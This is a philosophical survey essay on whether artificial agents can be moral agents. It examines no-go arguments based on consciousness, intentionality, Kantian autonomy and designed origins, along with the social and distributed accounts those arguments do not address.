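# Can artificial agents be moral agents? No-go arguments and the social and distributed accounts they reject

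## What a no-go argument claims and what it denies

A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. Most adults are moral agents, but newborn babies and thunderstorms are not. An artificial agent is a software system or robot that pursues goals with some independence from direct human control. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued for decades over whether an artificial agent could be a moral agent. A no-go argument is any argument that it cannot.

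Interest in whether artificial agents can be moral agents was at first mostly theoretical. *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* (Behdadi and Munthe, 2020) dates the practical interest to the preceding two decades, when developers began to put autonomous systems into transport, healthcare, finance, public decision-making and the armed forces. If such a system injures somebody, the machine may have done wrong, a person may have done wrong through it, or nobody may have done wrong. Anyone who accepts a no-go argument must rule out the first possibility and choose between the other two.

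### Agents, patients and blame

A moral patient is a being that others can wrong. A baby is a moral patient long before it is a moral agent, so a no-go argument normally leaves open whether people could wrong a machine. But some ethical theories make moral agency a criterion of moral standing, as Behdadi and Munthe note, and on those theories a machine that is not a moral agent may not be a moral patient either.

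Moral responsibility attaches to particular acts. People are morally responsible for an act, in the sense used here, when they can deserve praise or blame for it. A moral agent may therefore not be responsible for a given act, for instance because she could not have known its effects.

Much confusion in this debate comes from conflating being the source of a good or bad outcome, having a duty, and deserving blame, which can occur separately. In *Artificial agents and their moral nature* (2014), Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, uses the example of a search-and-rescue dog that finds a missing child to separate a moral source from a responsible one. The dog is the source of something good, but for the dog the search is a game. Floridi also cites Oedipus, who killed his father despite trying hard not to. Oedipus had the duty and was the source of the evil, but on Floridi's reading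 he was not to blame. A lifeguard on an empty beach has duties, though she has caused nothing and deserves no blame. A man who shoots at his neighbour and misses deserves blame without being the source of any injury.

Two people can agree on every fact about a machine and still disagree about whether it is a moral agent. The machine ethicists Anderson and Anderson, whose position Behdadi and Munthe discuss, think a machine could do the morally correct thing and justify it by citing a principle, while lacking the free will and intentionality that responsibility requires. Behdadi and Munthe see a problem with this view. People ordinarily assume that when a moral agent does something wrong, the wrongness reflects on the agent. If it does not, it is hard to see what the word "moral" adds.

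### The form of the argument

Most no-go arguments share one form:

1. A moral agent must have condition C.
2. Artificial agents lack C.
3. So artificial agents are not moral agents.

A no-go argument has two premises, that moral agency requires some condition C and that artificial agents cannot have C. The conclusion is that artificial agents cannot be moral agents. Consciousness, free will and the right kind of personal history have all served as C. The form is valid, so a critic has to reject one of the premises.

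The second premise comes in three strengths, and the conclusion is only as strong as the version chosen. Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of technology, defends the strongest version, concluding in *Computer systems* (2006) that computer systems "are not and can never be" independent moral agents. Brey (2014) is more cautious, saying that advanced robots may one day deliberate about morality in ways that resemble human deliberation, but "will likely lack" other features that full agency needs. That is a forecast about foreseeable technology, and it could turn out wrong even if Brey made no philosophical error. The weakest version concerns only present systems. It suits someone like the philosopher James Moor, who, according to Behdadi and Munthe, is open to the possibility that future machines will acquire free will.

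Different evidence bears on each premise. The first is a claim about what moral agency requires, so no test of a machine can settle it. Considered judgements about cases, a theory of why people praise and blame, or a study of how they actually do so can support it. It is false if some people whom everyone counts as moral agents lack C. Behdadi and Munthe warn of a "demarcation problem", in which a criterion strict enough to exclude machines may also exclude some human beings who ought to count, while loosening it to include all of them may let in some machines.

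The second premise is about machines, and the evidence it needs depends on its strength. For "not now", tests of current systems are the right evidence. "Not with foreseeable technology" needs an argument about where engineering is heading, and it becomes less credible each time a machine acquires an ability that the forecaster had thought out of reach. "Never" needs a reason why nothing that people build could have C, because one machine with C would refute it and no number of machines without C could establish it.

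There is also a trade-off between the premises. If C is something observers can check, such as reasons-responsiveness (the capacity to recognise reasons and to act differently when the reasons differ), the second premise can be tested and may one day be false. If C is phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to be in a state, behaviour alone can hardly refute the second premise, but the arguer must explain how anyone knows that other people meet the condition.

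### Johnson's conditions

Two conceptions of moral agency have dominated the debate. On the standard view, a moral agent needs rationality, free will or autonomy, and phenomenal consciousness. On the functionalist view, it needs only certain patterns of behaviour and response, whatever lies behind them. (Functionalism in the philosophy of mind is a separate doctrine about what mental states are.)

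Johnson is a leading defender of the standard view. She takes her conditions from the theory of action, the branch of philosophy that studies the difference between doing something and merely moving. For a piece of behaviour to count as an action open to moral evaluation, Johnson requires that:

1. the agent has an internal mental state, made up of beliefs, desires and other attitudes, one of which is an "intending to act";
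2. there is an outward, bodily event;
3. the internal state causes that event;
4. the event has an effect in the world;
5. the effect falls on a patient, someone it can help or harm.

Johnson grants that computers plausibly meet the last four conditions. A computer's internal states cause its outputs, and an output can switch off a life-support machine. Her whole case rests on the first condition, specifically on the intending to act. She illustrates it with two men, John and Jack, who have the same beliefs and desires about a woman named Mary and who each have a gun within reach. Only John shoots. The difference is that he freely formed an intending to act. Johnson holds that computers have no mental states, and that even if someone called their states mental, they would have no intendings that arise from freedom.

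Johnson considers the reply that some learning systems, such as neural networks, are not deterministic and so may be free in some sense. She answers that "we have no way of knowing" whether their indeterminacy resembles the human kind in the way that matters. This is a good reason to suspend judgement, but a poor one for concluding that computers can never be moral agents. That conclusion has to rest on her flat denial that computers have mental states and her claim that whatever they do remains a product of human design. Johnson also calls the non-deterministic character of human behaviour "somewhat mysterious" and holds that morality makes no sense without it. Behdadi and Munthe point out that she thereby assumes a contested theory of free will, on which a choice already fixed by earlier causes cannot be free. If people turn out to lack that kind of freedom, her first condition excludes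 them as well as machines.

Johnson argues that computers cannot be moral agents, but she does not think they are morally neutral. For her, a landmine that kills a child years after a war is quite unlike a falling rock, because people designed the mine to explode and put it there. She calls such artefacts "moral entities" and gives them a large place in morality.

### Floridi and Sanders's criteria

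Two years before Johnson's paper, Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, had proposed leaving mental states out altogether. Their central tool is the level of abstraction, a set of features that an observer chooses to track. A car's owner, mechanic and insurer track different features of the car and so describe it differently, though none of their descriptions is false. On this approach, the question of whether something is an agent has an answer only once the observer has fixed a level.

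At a suitable level an agent meets three criteria. It is interactive: it responds to a stimulus by changing state. It is autonomous: it can also change state without a stimulus. It is adaptable: it can change the rules by which it changes state. (Behdadi and Munthe rename the second criterion "independence", because philosophers usually mean something far more demanding by autonomy.)

Whether a machine counts as an agent can depend on the level at which it is observed. In the early 1960s the computer scientist Donald Michie described Menace, a device made of matchboxes that learns to play noughts and crosses. It has a matchbox for each of some 300 board positions, and coloured beads in each box stand for the possible moves. To move, an operator draws a bead at random from the box for the current position. The operator removes the beads that led to a loss, duplicates those that led to a draw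 and quadruples those that led to a win. In time the device stops losing. Floridi looks at it from three levels. Someone who watches a single game sees a player that is interactive and autonomous, but no sign of learning. Someone who watches a long tournament sees the play improve, so at that level Menace is also adaptable and counts as an agent. Someone who can see into the boxes finds only a fixed rule for adding and removing beads, so at that level Menace is not an agent.

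For Floridi, an action is morally significant if it can cause moral good or evil, and any agent capable of such an action is a moral agent. He imagines two hospital carers, H and W, who both meet the three criteria for agency. H kills a patient and W cures one. One carer is human and the other is a machine, but an observer at the chosen level cannot tell which. Floridi argues that if both acts are moral acts, both carers are moral agents. People judge whether such an agent is good or bad by setting a threshold for its conduct. For example, an email filter might count as good if the share of messages it misfiles stays below an agreed percentage.

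The two positions conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Floridi concedes that it would be "ridiculous" to praise or blame an artificial agent. He calls such agents accountable, by which he means that they are the source of the good or evil, but he denies that they are responsible. A moral agent in the ordinary sense is one that can be responsible, so the machines that Floridi and Sanders describe are not moral agents in that sense, and Johnson could accept nearly everything they say about what those machines do. They give a reason to keep a separate category for sources of harm that nobody can sensibly blame, but showing that a machine could deserve blame would take a further argument.

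Because observers can choose a level, whether a program counts as a moral agent can depend on their choice. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf, in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), compare the user's view of a program with its designer's view. They argue that if the table of rules controlling the program cannot change, the designer's view reveals a difference between the program and a human being, so the program is not a moral agent and its designer bears full responsibility. Floridi's defence is that people can rank levels by how informative they are or how much they explain. This works well enough for accountability but badly for blame, since whether a being deserves blame surely cannot depend on how closely an observer has looked. Yet Menace stops being an agent when somebody opens the matchboxes, even though the beads have not changed.

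### The individual as the unit

Johnson looks for mental states in one machine at a time, and Floridi and Sanders look for three kinds of behaviour in one system at a time. Both implicitly assume the individualist account, the view that whether something is a moral agent depends only on its own capacities and history. Most people take this view for granted rather than argue for it. Johnson and Powers observe that the debate has generally "presumed" an individual who acts from a first-person point of view.

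Social accounts hold instead that being a moral agent depends at least partly on one's place in practices such as blaming, praising and answering to others. If so, examining a machine's parts could not by itself settle whether it is a moral agent. Behdadi and Munthe go further and propose dropping that question and asking which of those practices should include machines.

On distributed accounts, a network of people and artefacts can have moral agency or responsibility, or its members can share it. Floridi (2016), for example, would assign responsibility to every part of a network that helped to cause a harm, regardless of intent.

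A no-go argument that relies on the individualist account does not refute the social or the distributed account. Johnson allows for this when she writes that computer systems cannot "by themselves" be moral agents but can be components of moral agency. The stronger conclusion, that machines have no share in moral agency under any description, requires an explicit argument for the individualist premise.

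### When an intuition is robust

Arguments for the first premise usually rest on an intuition. The reader imagines a robot that has killed someone, feels that blaming it would be absurd, and concludes that it lacks something blame requires. How much weight this intuition deserves depends on how robust it is, and an intuition is robust if it survives five tests.

*Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency* describes two androids, one that somebody operates and one whose programmer stores a set of instructions in it and then has nothing more to do with it. A person who refuses to blame the first but hesitates over the second has learned that they refused because the first android had an operator, not because it was a machine.

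Rewording the question can test intuitions about whether a robot is responsible. "The robot caused her death", "the robot did wrong" and "the robot deserves blame" are different claims, and respondents to a survey about whether the robot was "responsible" may be answering any of them. If their verdict changes when the question is more exact, their original intuition was about the word "responsible".

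The next step is to check whether other groups share the intuition. Philosophers may find the standard view's verdicts obvious because they have spent years with it. If engineers, nurses or people in another country do not share an intuition, it needs some defence before it can serve as a premise.

Time for reflection also matters, because a first reaction to a case can fade once people hear the best opposing argument or realize that the principle behind their reaction would excuse humans they want to blame.

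The last question is what produces the intuition, since some causes have nothing to do with whether it is true. Johnson thinks it dangerous to treat computers as independent moral agents, because doing so draws attention away from the people who build and deploy them. That worry is reasonable and may well lead people to feel that machines cannot be agents, but it would have that effect whether or not machines could be. In the other direction, a system that apologises fluently may leave its users feeling that somebody is in there, and that feeling may come entirely from the phrasing.

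An intuition can be nearly universal and still fail this last test. Agreement is evidence for a claim only to the extent that people would be less likely to agree if the claim were false. If almost everyone would recoil from blaming a machine even if it deserved blame, then their agreement is not evidence that it doesn't, however many people are polled.

We have a particular reason to expect this sort of shared error about artificial agents. Until recently, nearly every being that could reason about morality, explain itself and answer a complaint was also conscious, alive, human and brought up by other humans. People learned to blame and forgive when these features came together, so they had little chance to find out which of them blame depends on. Floridi makes the related argument that the vocabulary of responsibility grew up around human psychological and educational needs, and that its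 awkward fit with machines is at most a hint about whether they could be moral agents.

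## Arguments that moral agency needs an inner life

Every human moral agent is conscious, and those who doubt that machines can be moral agents often think consciousness is required. They argue that a machine without subjective experience cannot really choose, care or do wrong, even if it can reason about right and wrong and explain its choices.

The consciousness in question is phenomenal consciousness, which philosophers distinguish from access consciousness. A mental state is access conscious when memory, reasoning and other mental systems can use the information in it. A machine could plausibly have access consciousness without feeling anything. The philosopher Neil Levy thinks that only access consciousness matters for moral responsibility. Madva (2019) disputes this in *Equal Rights for Zombies?*. Sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain, is narrower than phenomenal consciousness.

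### Choice, knowledge and shame

The philosopher Kenneth Einar Himma gave one version of the argument in 2009:

1. A moral agent must be able to choose its acts freely and must know right from wrong.
2. Both capacities presuppose consciousness.
3. So a moral agent must be conscious.
4. An artificial agent that is not conscious is therefore not a moral agent.

For Himma, an agent chooses freely only if it directly causes what it does. If A injects B with a drug that makes B uncontrollably angry, B does not freely choose what he does next. To know right from wrong, an agent must understand concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", grasp basic principles such as the one against harming people, see which facts make a principle relevant, and apply it correctly in clear cases.

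Himma acknowledges that none of these conditions mentions consciousness. He finds it reasonable to think that they presuppose it, but someone could accept all of them and still believe that a machine without feelings might meet them. He has a better argument from accountability, which is that praise and censure are rational responses only to beings that can feel things like pride and shame. It does seem pointless to censure something that cannot feel bad about it.

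However, people also blame the dead, who can no longer feel shame. Himma could fairly answer that the dead were capable of shame when they acted, but he would then have to give up the idea that blame needs a target who will feel it. He would need another reason to think that a capacity for shame is what makes a wrongdoer deserve blame.

### Valuing and moral reasons

One such reason might be that nothing matters to a being that feels nothing. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, builds her argument on this thought. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically and functionally identical to a person but has no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity, betray its friends and apologise just as people do, without ever feeling guilt or pain. Véliz thinks that algorithms are already a partial version of this. They decide who gets a job or a loan, and there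 is nothing it is like to be one. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
2. A being can act for a moral reason only if it values something, so that the reason matters to it.
3. Only a being that can feel pleasure and pain can value anything.
4. Algorithms cannot feel pleasure or pain.
5. So algorithms are not moral agents.

Suppose a robot is built to carry groceries for people who are struggling. According to Véliz, a person's aching arms trigger an instruction in the robot but don't give it a reason to help. It doesn't want to relieve the ache and doesn't know what an ache is like. Its "values" are items on a list with numerical weights. Véliz thinks a moral agent must have felt some pain, though not every kind, since someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour.

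Véliz predicts that no machine without sentience will ever behave like a competent moral agent. She argues that programmers can give a machine only proxies for moral reasons, and that these proxies fail in cases nobody foresaw. For example, a machine instructed not to make people cry would refuse to vaccinate children. This is a claim about engineering, and building a sufficiently capable machine without sentience would refute it. Véliz also wrote that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only program it. Users can now change a chatbot's answers by arguing with it, so her point must be that the chatbot does not respond to the argument *as a reason*.

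Véliz also claims that a machine would not be a moral agent even if it behaved like one, a claim that no behaviour could refute. She answers the objection that such behaviour is enough mainly with a worry she shares with Johnson, that calling algorithms moral agents would let the people behind them escape responsibility. That worry does not bear on whether the machines are moral agents.

### Moral emotions

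Rodogno (2016) argues that machines without emotions cannot even have the concept of moral wrongness. The philosopher Jen Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, sets out his reasoning before criticising it. In numbered form:

1. A moral agent must have the concept *morally wrong*.
2. To use this concept correctly, one must "master the normative attribution of certain emotions", that is, know when emotions such as guilt are warranted.
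3. Nobody can master this without feeling moral emotions.
4. A being without phenomenal consciousness feels no emotions.
5. So a being without phenomenal consciousness is not a moral agent.

Rodogno compares wrongness with colour. He imagines a blind woman with a device that tells her the light frequency of everything she touches. She can draw most of the inferences about colour that sighted people draw. But she cannot grasp why some colours are associated with calm and others with tiredness, since these associations depend on what the colours look like. Similarly, he thinks, anyone who doesn't feel moral emotions cannot know some of what there is to know about wrongness.

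The third premise is the weak point. Knowing when an emotion is warranted is different from having it. A man who has never been jealous may be an excellent judge of whether his friend has grounds for jealousy. He probably learned to judge this partly from his other emotions, and Rodogno also argues that people need emotions in their moral development. But the way humans acquire a concept does not show that nothing could acquire it another way.

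### Commitment and random sampling

The arguments so far concern machines in general. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, concentrates on large language models, the systems behind current chatbots, and on others that generate their output in the same way:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that makes commitments.
2. Making commitments requires intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to take actions as one's own.
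3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the capacity to take actions as their own.
5. So language models are not morally responsible for anything.

Intentionality is the property of being about something. When someone sees a dog and thinks "there is a dog in the yard", the thought is about the dog, and it has this meaning for the person thinking it. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty, not mistaken. Keshet calls the thought's intentionality intrinsic and the thermometer's derived, and says that language models, like the thermometer, have only derived intentionality.

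The title refers to how these models produce text. At each step, a model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a sampling procedure picks one. The procedure may always take the most probable token or draw at random from the few most probable. Random draws explain why the same question can get different answers. Keshet argues that this variation is not evidence of choice, because randomness makes an outcome less predictable but does not make it anyone's own.

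He is right about that, but the point refutes only people who infer freedom from randomness. If a developer sets a model always to take the most probable token, the randomness disappears, but that does not settle whether the computation behind the probabilities involves any weighing of reasons. Similarly, some random noise in a person's nerve cells would not show that she never chooses anything.

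The argument therefore depends mostly on the fourth premise. Keshet cites John Searle's argument that manipulating symbols by rules does not amount to understanding them, and Stevan Harnad's argument that symbols need some connection to the world to have meaning of their own. He adds that training rewards a model for predicting the next token, not for grasping truths. But training could produce understanding without directly rewarding it, as natural selection favours reproduction and still produced animals that understand things. Keshet's description of training is also incomplete, since developers now train many models further by having them generate whole answers and rewarding the better ones.

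Keshet's most concrete evidence is that a model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep promises and in another justify breaking them, with no capacity to reconcile the two. This does look like a lack of commitment. People are inconsistent too, though they can usually feel embarrassed when someone points it out. Researchers can test whether a given model sticks to what it has said and revises it when challenged. If a model did both, Keshet could still say that it was only simulating commitment, but his argument would then depend entirely on the claim that nothing the model says has meaning for it.

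### Building a moral agent without consciousness

Semler imagines that philosophers join a team of computer scientists who want to build a robot that is a moral agent. The team can give the robot any capacity except consciousness. She goes through four capacities that moral agency plausibly requires and argues that the team could install each of them.

Semler starts with action, because a moral agent must be able to do things intentionally. Like Johnson, she takes this to depend on beliefs, desires and intentions, but she argues that none of them has to be felt. Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country, and uses that belief when she packs her passport for Zurich, but there is nothing it is like for her to have the belief. Thea can want a marker to write on a whiteboard without feeling any longing for it. Intentions need not be felt either, because having one is largely a matter of having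 a plan.

But Kaitlyn and Thea are both conscious, so Semler's examples cannot rule out the objection that an unfelt belief counts as Kaitlyn's only because she could bring it to mind. Her better argument is that the main theories of belief define it by internal representations, patterns of behaviour or causal role, without reference to experience. If she is right, a machine could satisfy Johnson's requirement of an "intending to act" without being conscious, provided it had mental states at all.

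Semler next turns to moral concepts. She takes having a concept to mean, roughly, being able to use it accurately and flexibly. She accepts that a robot could not know what pain feels like, but argues that it could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is generally bad, and how pain changes what people do. We already rely on this third-person concept of pain whenever somebody else is in pain.

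She replies that Rodogno asks too much. It is implausible that his blind woman lacks the concept *red* because she cannot make a few inferences. In any case, the woman can learn that blue calms people, and even learn why by studying the brain. Nor should anyone assume in advance that a machine without feelings would misapply the word "wrong", since a zombie, by definition, would apply it exactly as people do.

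Semler divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three parts.

The robot must notice morally relevant features of a situation. Humans often do this through feeling, but an agent only needs to get the information. A person can learn from a report that someone's rights have been violated, for example, without feeling anything.

A moral agent must also treat moral features as reasons. Suppose Aleks can take a short way home that would injure a bystander or a longer one that would not. He is sensitive to a moral feature if he notices the likely injury, and he recognises a moral reason if he also counts it against the short route. Semler sees no need for feeling here either. A robot that believes helping a stranger is right, wants to do what is right, and helps for that reason has acted for a moral reason.

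Finally, the robot must be able to control its decisions based on reasons, so that it would decide differently if the reasons were different. For example, someone dividing money between two people should divide it differently after learning that one stole from the other. Véliz objects that an agent must "feel the pull" of a reason to be moved by it. Semler replies that people often decide this way, but that this doesn't show it is the only way. People sometimes do the right thing even when all their feelings favor the opposite. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argue that no programmer could reduce morality to rules. Semler replies that this would be a problem with programming, not with a lack of consciousness.

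The last capacity is moral understanding. A person could follow a moral rulebook perfectly and have no idea why its rules are right. Semler borrows a list of six abilities from Alison Hills, who supervised her doctoral thesis together with Véliz. Suppose that it was wrong of Ann to read her brother's diary because he had trusted her not to. Someone who understands why it was wrong can:

1. follow this explanation when somebody else gives it;
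2. give it in her own words;
3. conclude from the broken trust that Ann acted wrongly;
4. draw the corresponding conclusion about a similar case, such as opening a friend's letters;
5. supply the explanation on hearing only that Ann acted wrongly;
6. supply the corresponding explanation for the similar case.

All six are abilities to reason and explain, and none of them obviously involves feeling. Some philosophers think the list leaves out empathy, and both sides cite psychopaths to support their view. Semler answers that an agent can accurately represent what others feel, and reason about it, without feeling it too.

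Véliz's subtler objection is that even if we can understand pains we have never had, we may do so by extending the ones we have had, and a being with no experience would have nothing to extend. Semler doubts that this extension explains our understanding, since having been sad doesn't entitle someone to claim to understand depression, and people grasp that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer without any idea of what its suffering is like.

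These examples are less decisive than Semler suggests, because the people in them have all felt pain. Explanations of why an act was wrong often end with "because it hurt him". Anyone who has been hurt can see why that counts against the act, but a being that had never felt anything would have to accept it without seeing why. Many wrongs do not involve pain, though. A robot could understand what is unfair about a rigged competition as well as anyone, and Semler reasonably asks why understanding morality as a whole should depend on one kind of experience. She admits that her own claim is partly speculative, since nothing yet exists that has moral understanding without consciousness.

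### Motivation and the true sense of moral agency

A robot might have all four capacities and still be indifferent to morality. Véliz takes from David Hume the view that beliefs never move anyone to act morally without sentiments or passions. On her reading, these have to be experiences.

Semler replies that people do not do everything for the sake of how it will make them feel. Most philosophers reject the theory that they do, and Kantians hold that duty should move us whatever we feel. The robot could also have desires, including a desire that other people do well. It might have fewer selfish desires than we do, since getting what it wanted would give it no pleasure.

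The disagreement about motivation comes from different views of what a desire is. Many modern followers of Hume define a desire as a state that combines with beliefs to produce action. On that definition, Véliz can keep Hume's claim that belief alone does not motivate, but the robot still counts as motivated because it has desires too. To exclude it, she has to show that an unfelt desire is not a desire, or at least not the kind that amounts to caring.

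Another objection is that Semler's robot merely resembles a moral agent. She answers that it fits the ordinary definition, because it can act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does. A critic who says that only conscious intentional actions count must explain why, without implying that people are not moral agents whenever they act without conscious thought. Semler concedes that her argument will not convince those who put emotions at the centre of responsibility, as P. F. Strawson and David Shoemaker do, but she claims that everyone else now has to say what the robot lacks. The concession is large, because Strawson's and Shoemaker's theories are among the most influential accounts of blame.

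### What a zombie lacks

A zombie is a functional duplicate of a person that lacks only experience, so it should make it easy to test whether moral agency needs an inner life. Semler imagines a zombie that has harmed somebody. It can explain why it did so and why it was wrong, and it offers the victim compensation. Because it would also behave as a person would in every situation that never arises, it must be able to recognise a wrong, stop, and make amends. But it doesn't feel pain, remorse or concern. If it says "I feel terrible" when it apologises, that statement is false, and the victim might reasonably object to it.

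None of this seems to free the zombie from duties. A being has a duty to stop hurting people only if it can recognise that it is hurting them and stop, and the zombie can do both. Véliz offers a counterexample in which a woman asks a zombie to get off her foot because it hurts. Véliz doubts that a zombie that has never felt pain is responding to the woman's reason when it moves. But the zombie moves because she is in pain, and it would have stayed put if she had only been testing its hearing, so her reason makes the same difference to its conduct as it would to ours.

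Whether a zombie can deserve blame depends on what blame involves. When people blame someone, they may judge that she did wrong without an excuse, or demand an explanation and an apology. They may also want her to suffer for it, if only by feeling guilty. A zombie can do wrong without an excuse, and it can explain itself and apologise, but it cannot suffer. Véliz observes that locking up a robot would be theatre, and so would locking up a zombie. A zombie can therefore deserve blame as much as anyone if that means having knowingly done wrong without an excuse, but not if it means deserving to feel guilty.

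Semler's doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), distinguishes deontic moral agents, whose actions can be wrong, from responsible moral agents, who can also be responsible for those actions. The zombie's lack of feeling gives no good reason to deny that it is a deontic moral agent, but whether it is a responsible one depends on the theory of blame.

There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on the zombie case. First, if the right functional organisation is enough to make something conscious, as some philosophers believe, then a functional duplicate without consciousness is impossible and our intuitions about it are poor evidence. Second, no present algorithm is close to being a functional duplicate of a person, so someone who thinks that zombies are moral agents can still deny that existing machines are. In her thesis, Semler denies that existing AI systems are moral agents.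 She argues that they have no mental states and therefore cannot act intentionally, and that they also lack moral understanding and responsiveness to moral reasons.

### Kantian duty without a Kantian agent

Kantians have a different inner requirement, which concerns the source of an agent's principles and not its feelings. Sanwoolu (2025), in *Kantian deontology for AI*, accepts this argument against machines:

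1. A moral agent in Kant's sense gives itself the moral law through its own reason and acts out of respect for it.
2. AI systems act on rules, objectives and statistical patterns that come from outside them.
3. So AI systems are not moral agents in Kant's sense.

Sanwoolu accepts a no-go argument but, unusually, also argues that AI can follow Kantian ethics. She relies on Kant's Formula of Universal Law, which tells an agent to act only on a maxim that it could will everyone to act on. A maxim is the principle behind an action, such as "I will break a promise whenever it suits me". A machine can run this test without respecting anything. Sanwoolu compares it to a child who tells the truth because her parents do, and who therefore does the right thing before she is a moral agent. On this view, machines can be "morally constrained" without being "morally accountable".

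The obvious difficulty is that the result of the test depends on how the machine words the maxim. Sanwoolu asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, to judge as a Kantian whether Harry had acted permissibly in baking bread in an inefficient oven, without saying why he used it. Gemini supplied the maxim that he would use such an oven even though it wastes energy, and judged his action impermissible. When she asked for other possible maxims, it suggested that he might have been unable to afford a better oven, and called this case "trickier".

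Human Kantians handle this problem with practical judgement, the ability to see which features of a situation a maxim should mention. For example, if Toby used threats to extract a promise of $5,000, the maxim about whether to pay him should mention the threats. Sanwoolu thinks that language models have a functional equivalent, because they weigh each part of a text in light of the rest. Models are sensitive to context, but a feature can help predict a text without being morally relevant, and her exchange with Gemini shows how easily a model can fill in a motive that nobody gave it.

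Her proposal shows that someone who accepts a no-go argument can still use moral principles to design machines. But the comparison with a child raises a problem for her first conclusion, because children become moral agents partly by imitation. She needs to explain what a child gains while growing up that a machine never could.

### Which machines the arguments exclude

Himma, Véliz and Rodogno argue that machines without consciousness cannot be moral agents, but none of their arguments would exclude a conscious machine with the right feelings. Véliz says that robots might one day have desires and values of their own, but only if they were sentient. Concluding that no machine could ever be a moral agent requires the further premise that no machine could ever be conscious. Véliz mentions that sentience might require a biological body, but does not argue for it.

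Keshet's conclusion covers language models and similar systems, whether or not anyone thinks they are conscious. Some of the arguments he relies on apply more widely than others. A robot that learned the meanings of words by moving around and handling things might satisfy Harnad, while Searle's argument, if sound, applies to any machine that only manipulates symbols by rules. The Kantian argument could exclude even a conscious machine, because a machine whose designers gave it feelings and also fixed the law it followed would not have given that law to itself. But not every possible machine would necessarily be in this position, and humans also get many of their principles from other people.

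Both sides in this dispute ask what a single being has inside it. Semler defends the robot on the same individualist terms that Véliz uses to attack it. Himma comes closest to a social account when he says that accountability makes sense only for beings we can rationally praise and censure, but he thinks the being's own capacities determine whether we can. None of these arguments addresses whether holding one another to account could itself help make someone a moral agent.

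These arguments do not rule out distributed accounts either. Semler notes that many philosophers count companies as moral agents even though companies are not conscious. A defender of the consciousness requirement can answer that the people in a company are conscious. But a network of people and machines also has conscious members, so the defender needs another reason to deny that the network can be a moral agent.

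## Arguments from programming and design

Some philosophers argue that a machine whose aims other people chose would not be a moral agent, even if it were conscious, felt guilt and understood why it is wrong to hurt people. Their arguments concern where a machine's rules and values came from, and the more ambitious ones are meant to hold even for a machine with every capacity that a person has.

### Intentionality from the designer

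Johnson gives the simplest version of the argument. She allows that computer systems have a kind of intentionality, since a program is directed at certain inputs and results, but holds that designers put it there. When someone uses a computer to do something, she finds three kinds of intentionality involved: the designer's, the system's and the user's. The system's depends on the other two. This is why she can say that a landmine has a role in morality without calling it an agent.

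Johnson's account has a gap as a no-go argument. A teacher may give a pupil knowledge of French, but the pupil is still the one who knows it. Johnson would reply that the pupil has mental states and a computer does not. If so, the lack of mental states excludes the computer, and the designer's role adds nothing to the argument. An argument from design has to explain why a machine's origins would matter even if it had a mind.

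### Rules that come from outside

Hew (2014), in *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies*, gives the example of a mousetrap, which follows a rule (spring if the pressure on the trigger passes a threshold) but deserves no praise or blame, because people supplied the rule. Hew generalises from this that an agent is not a moral agent if its rules, and the mechanisms that supplied them, came entirely from humans outside it.

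To apply the test to a system S, one identifies the supplier of its rules, S′, then the supplier of the rules of S′, S″, and so on. A system can have several suppliers, so there may be many such chains. S fails if every chain reaches, after a finite number of steps, a human being who is external to all the systems earlier in the chain. The humans at the ends of the chains then hold all the responsibility for what S does.

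A machine-learning system can change its own rules, but Hew argues that it does so through a learning program that itself stays as a human programmer wrote it. He makes a similar argument about evolutionary computing, in which a program breeds candidate solutions to a problem and discards the worse ones, because people specify how candidates reproduce and which of them survive. If somebody builds a machine that builds another machine, and so on until the last one produces a mousetrap, Hew holds that the result is an ordinary mousetrap and that the builder remains responsible for it, however many generations of machines come in between.

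A machine could escape this argument only if it rewrote the rules of a system that had supplied its own. Tracing the source of its rules would then lead round in a loop and never reach an outside human. Hew suggests that neural networks might one day achieve this if the states of some units came to set the rules for others, but not if people fixed those states by training. He claims only that such a loop is beyond foreseeable technology, not that it is impossible.

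People are the hard case for this test because an adult got her rules from her genes and from other humans, her parents and teachers. Hew proposes that an adult in her right mind counts among the suppliers of her own rules, so that one of her chains runs S, S, S without end. This gives the right result, but only by stipulation. Presumably she earns her place in the chain by thinking about her rules and changing some of them. But she does so with habits of thought that she first acquired from others, and Hew objects to the learning program precisely because its mechanism came from others. He needs to explain what a person can add to the rules and habits she was given that a learning machine could not add to its own.

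### Values that an agent cannot shed

Critics of machine agency often name a capacity that robots lack, and roboticists reply that they will build it into the next generation. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), Hakli and Mäkelä avoid this exchange by imagining robots that are conscious, have emotions, and can reflect on their values and adopt the ones that reasons best support. They argue that such a robot might still not be responsible for anything, because somebody engineered these capacities.

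These arguments rely on a history condition, which requires that nobody installed an agent's values in a way that bypassed its own control. The philosopher Alfred Mele supports this condition with a story about two colleagues. Ann does philosophy for twelve hours a day and enjoys nearly every minute. Beth is just as talented but values many things above philosophy, for reasons she has refined over years. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. When persuasion fails, he secretly hires brainwashers, who erase Beth's competing values and give her Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann, loves it, and approves of her new life when she reflects on it. The two women are now psychologically alike in the respects that seem to matter, yet Mele judges that only Ann is autonomous. If so, autonomy depends partly on how a person came to have her values.

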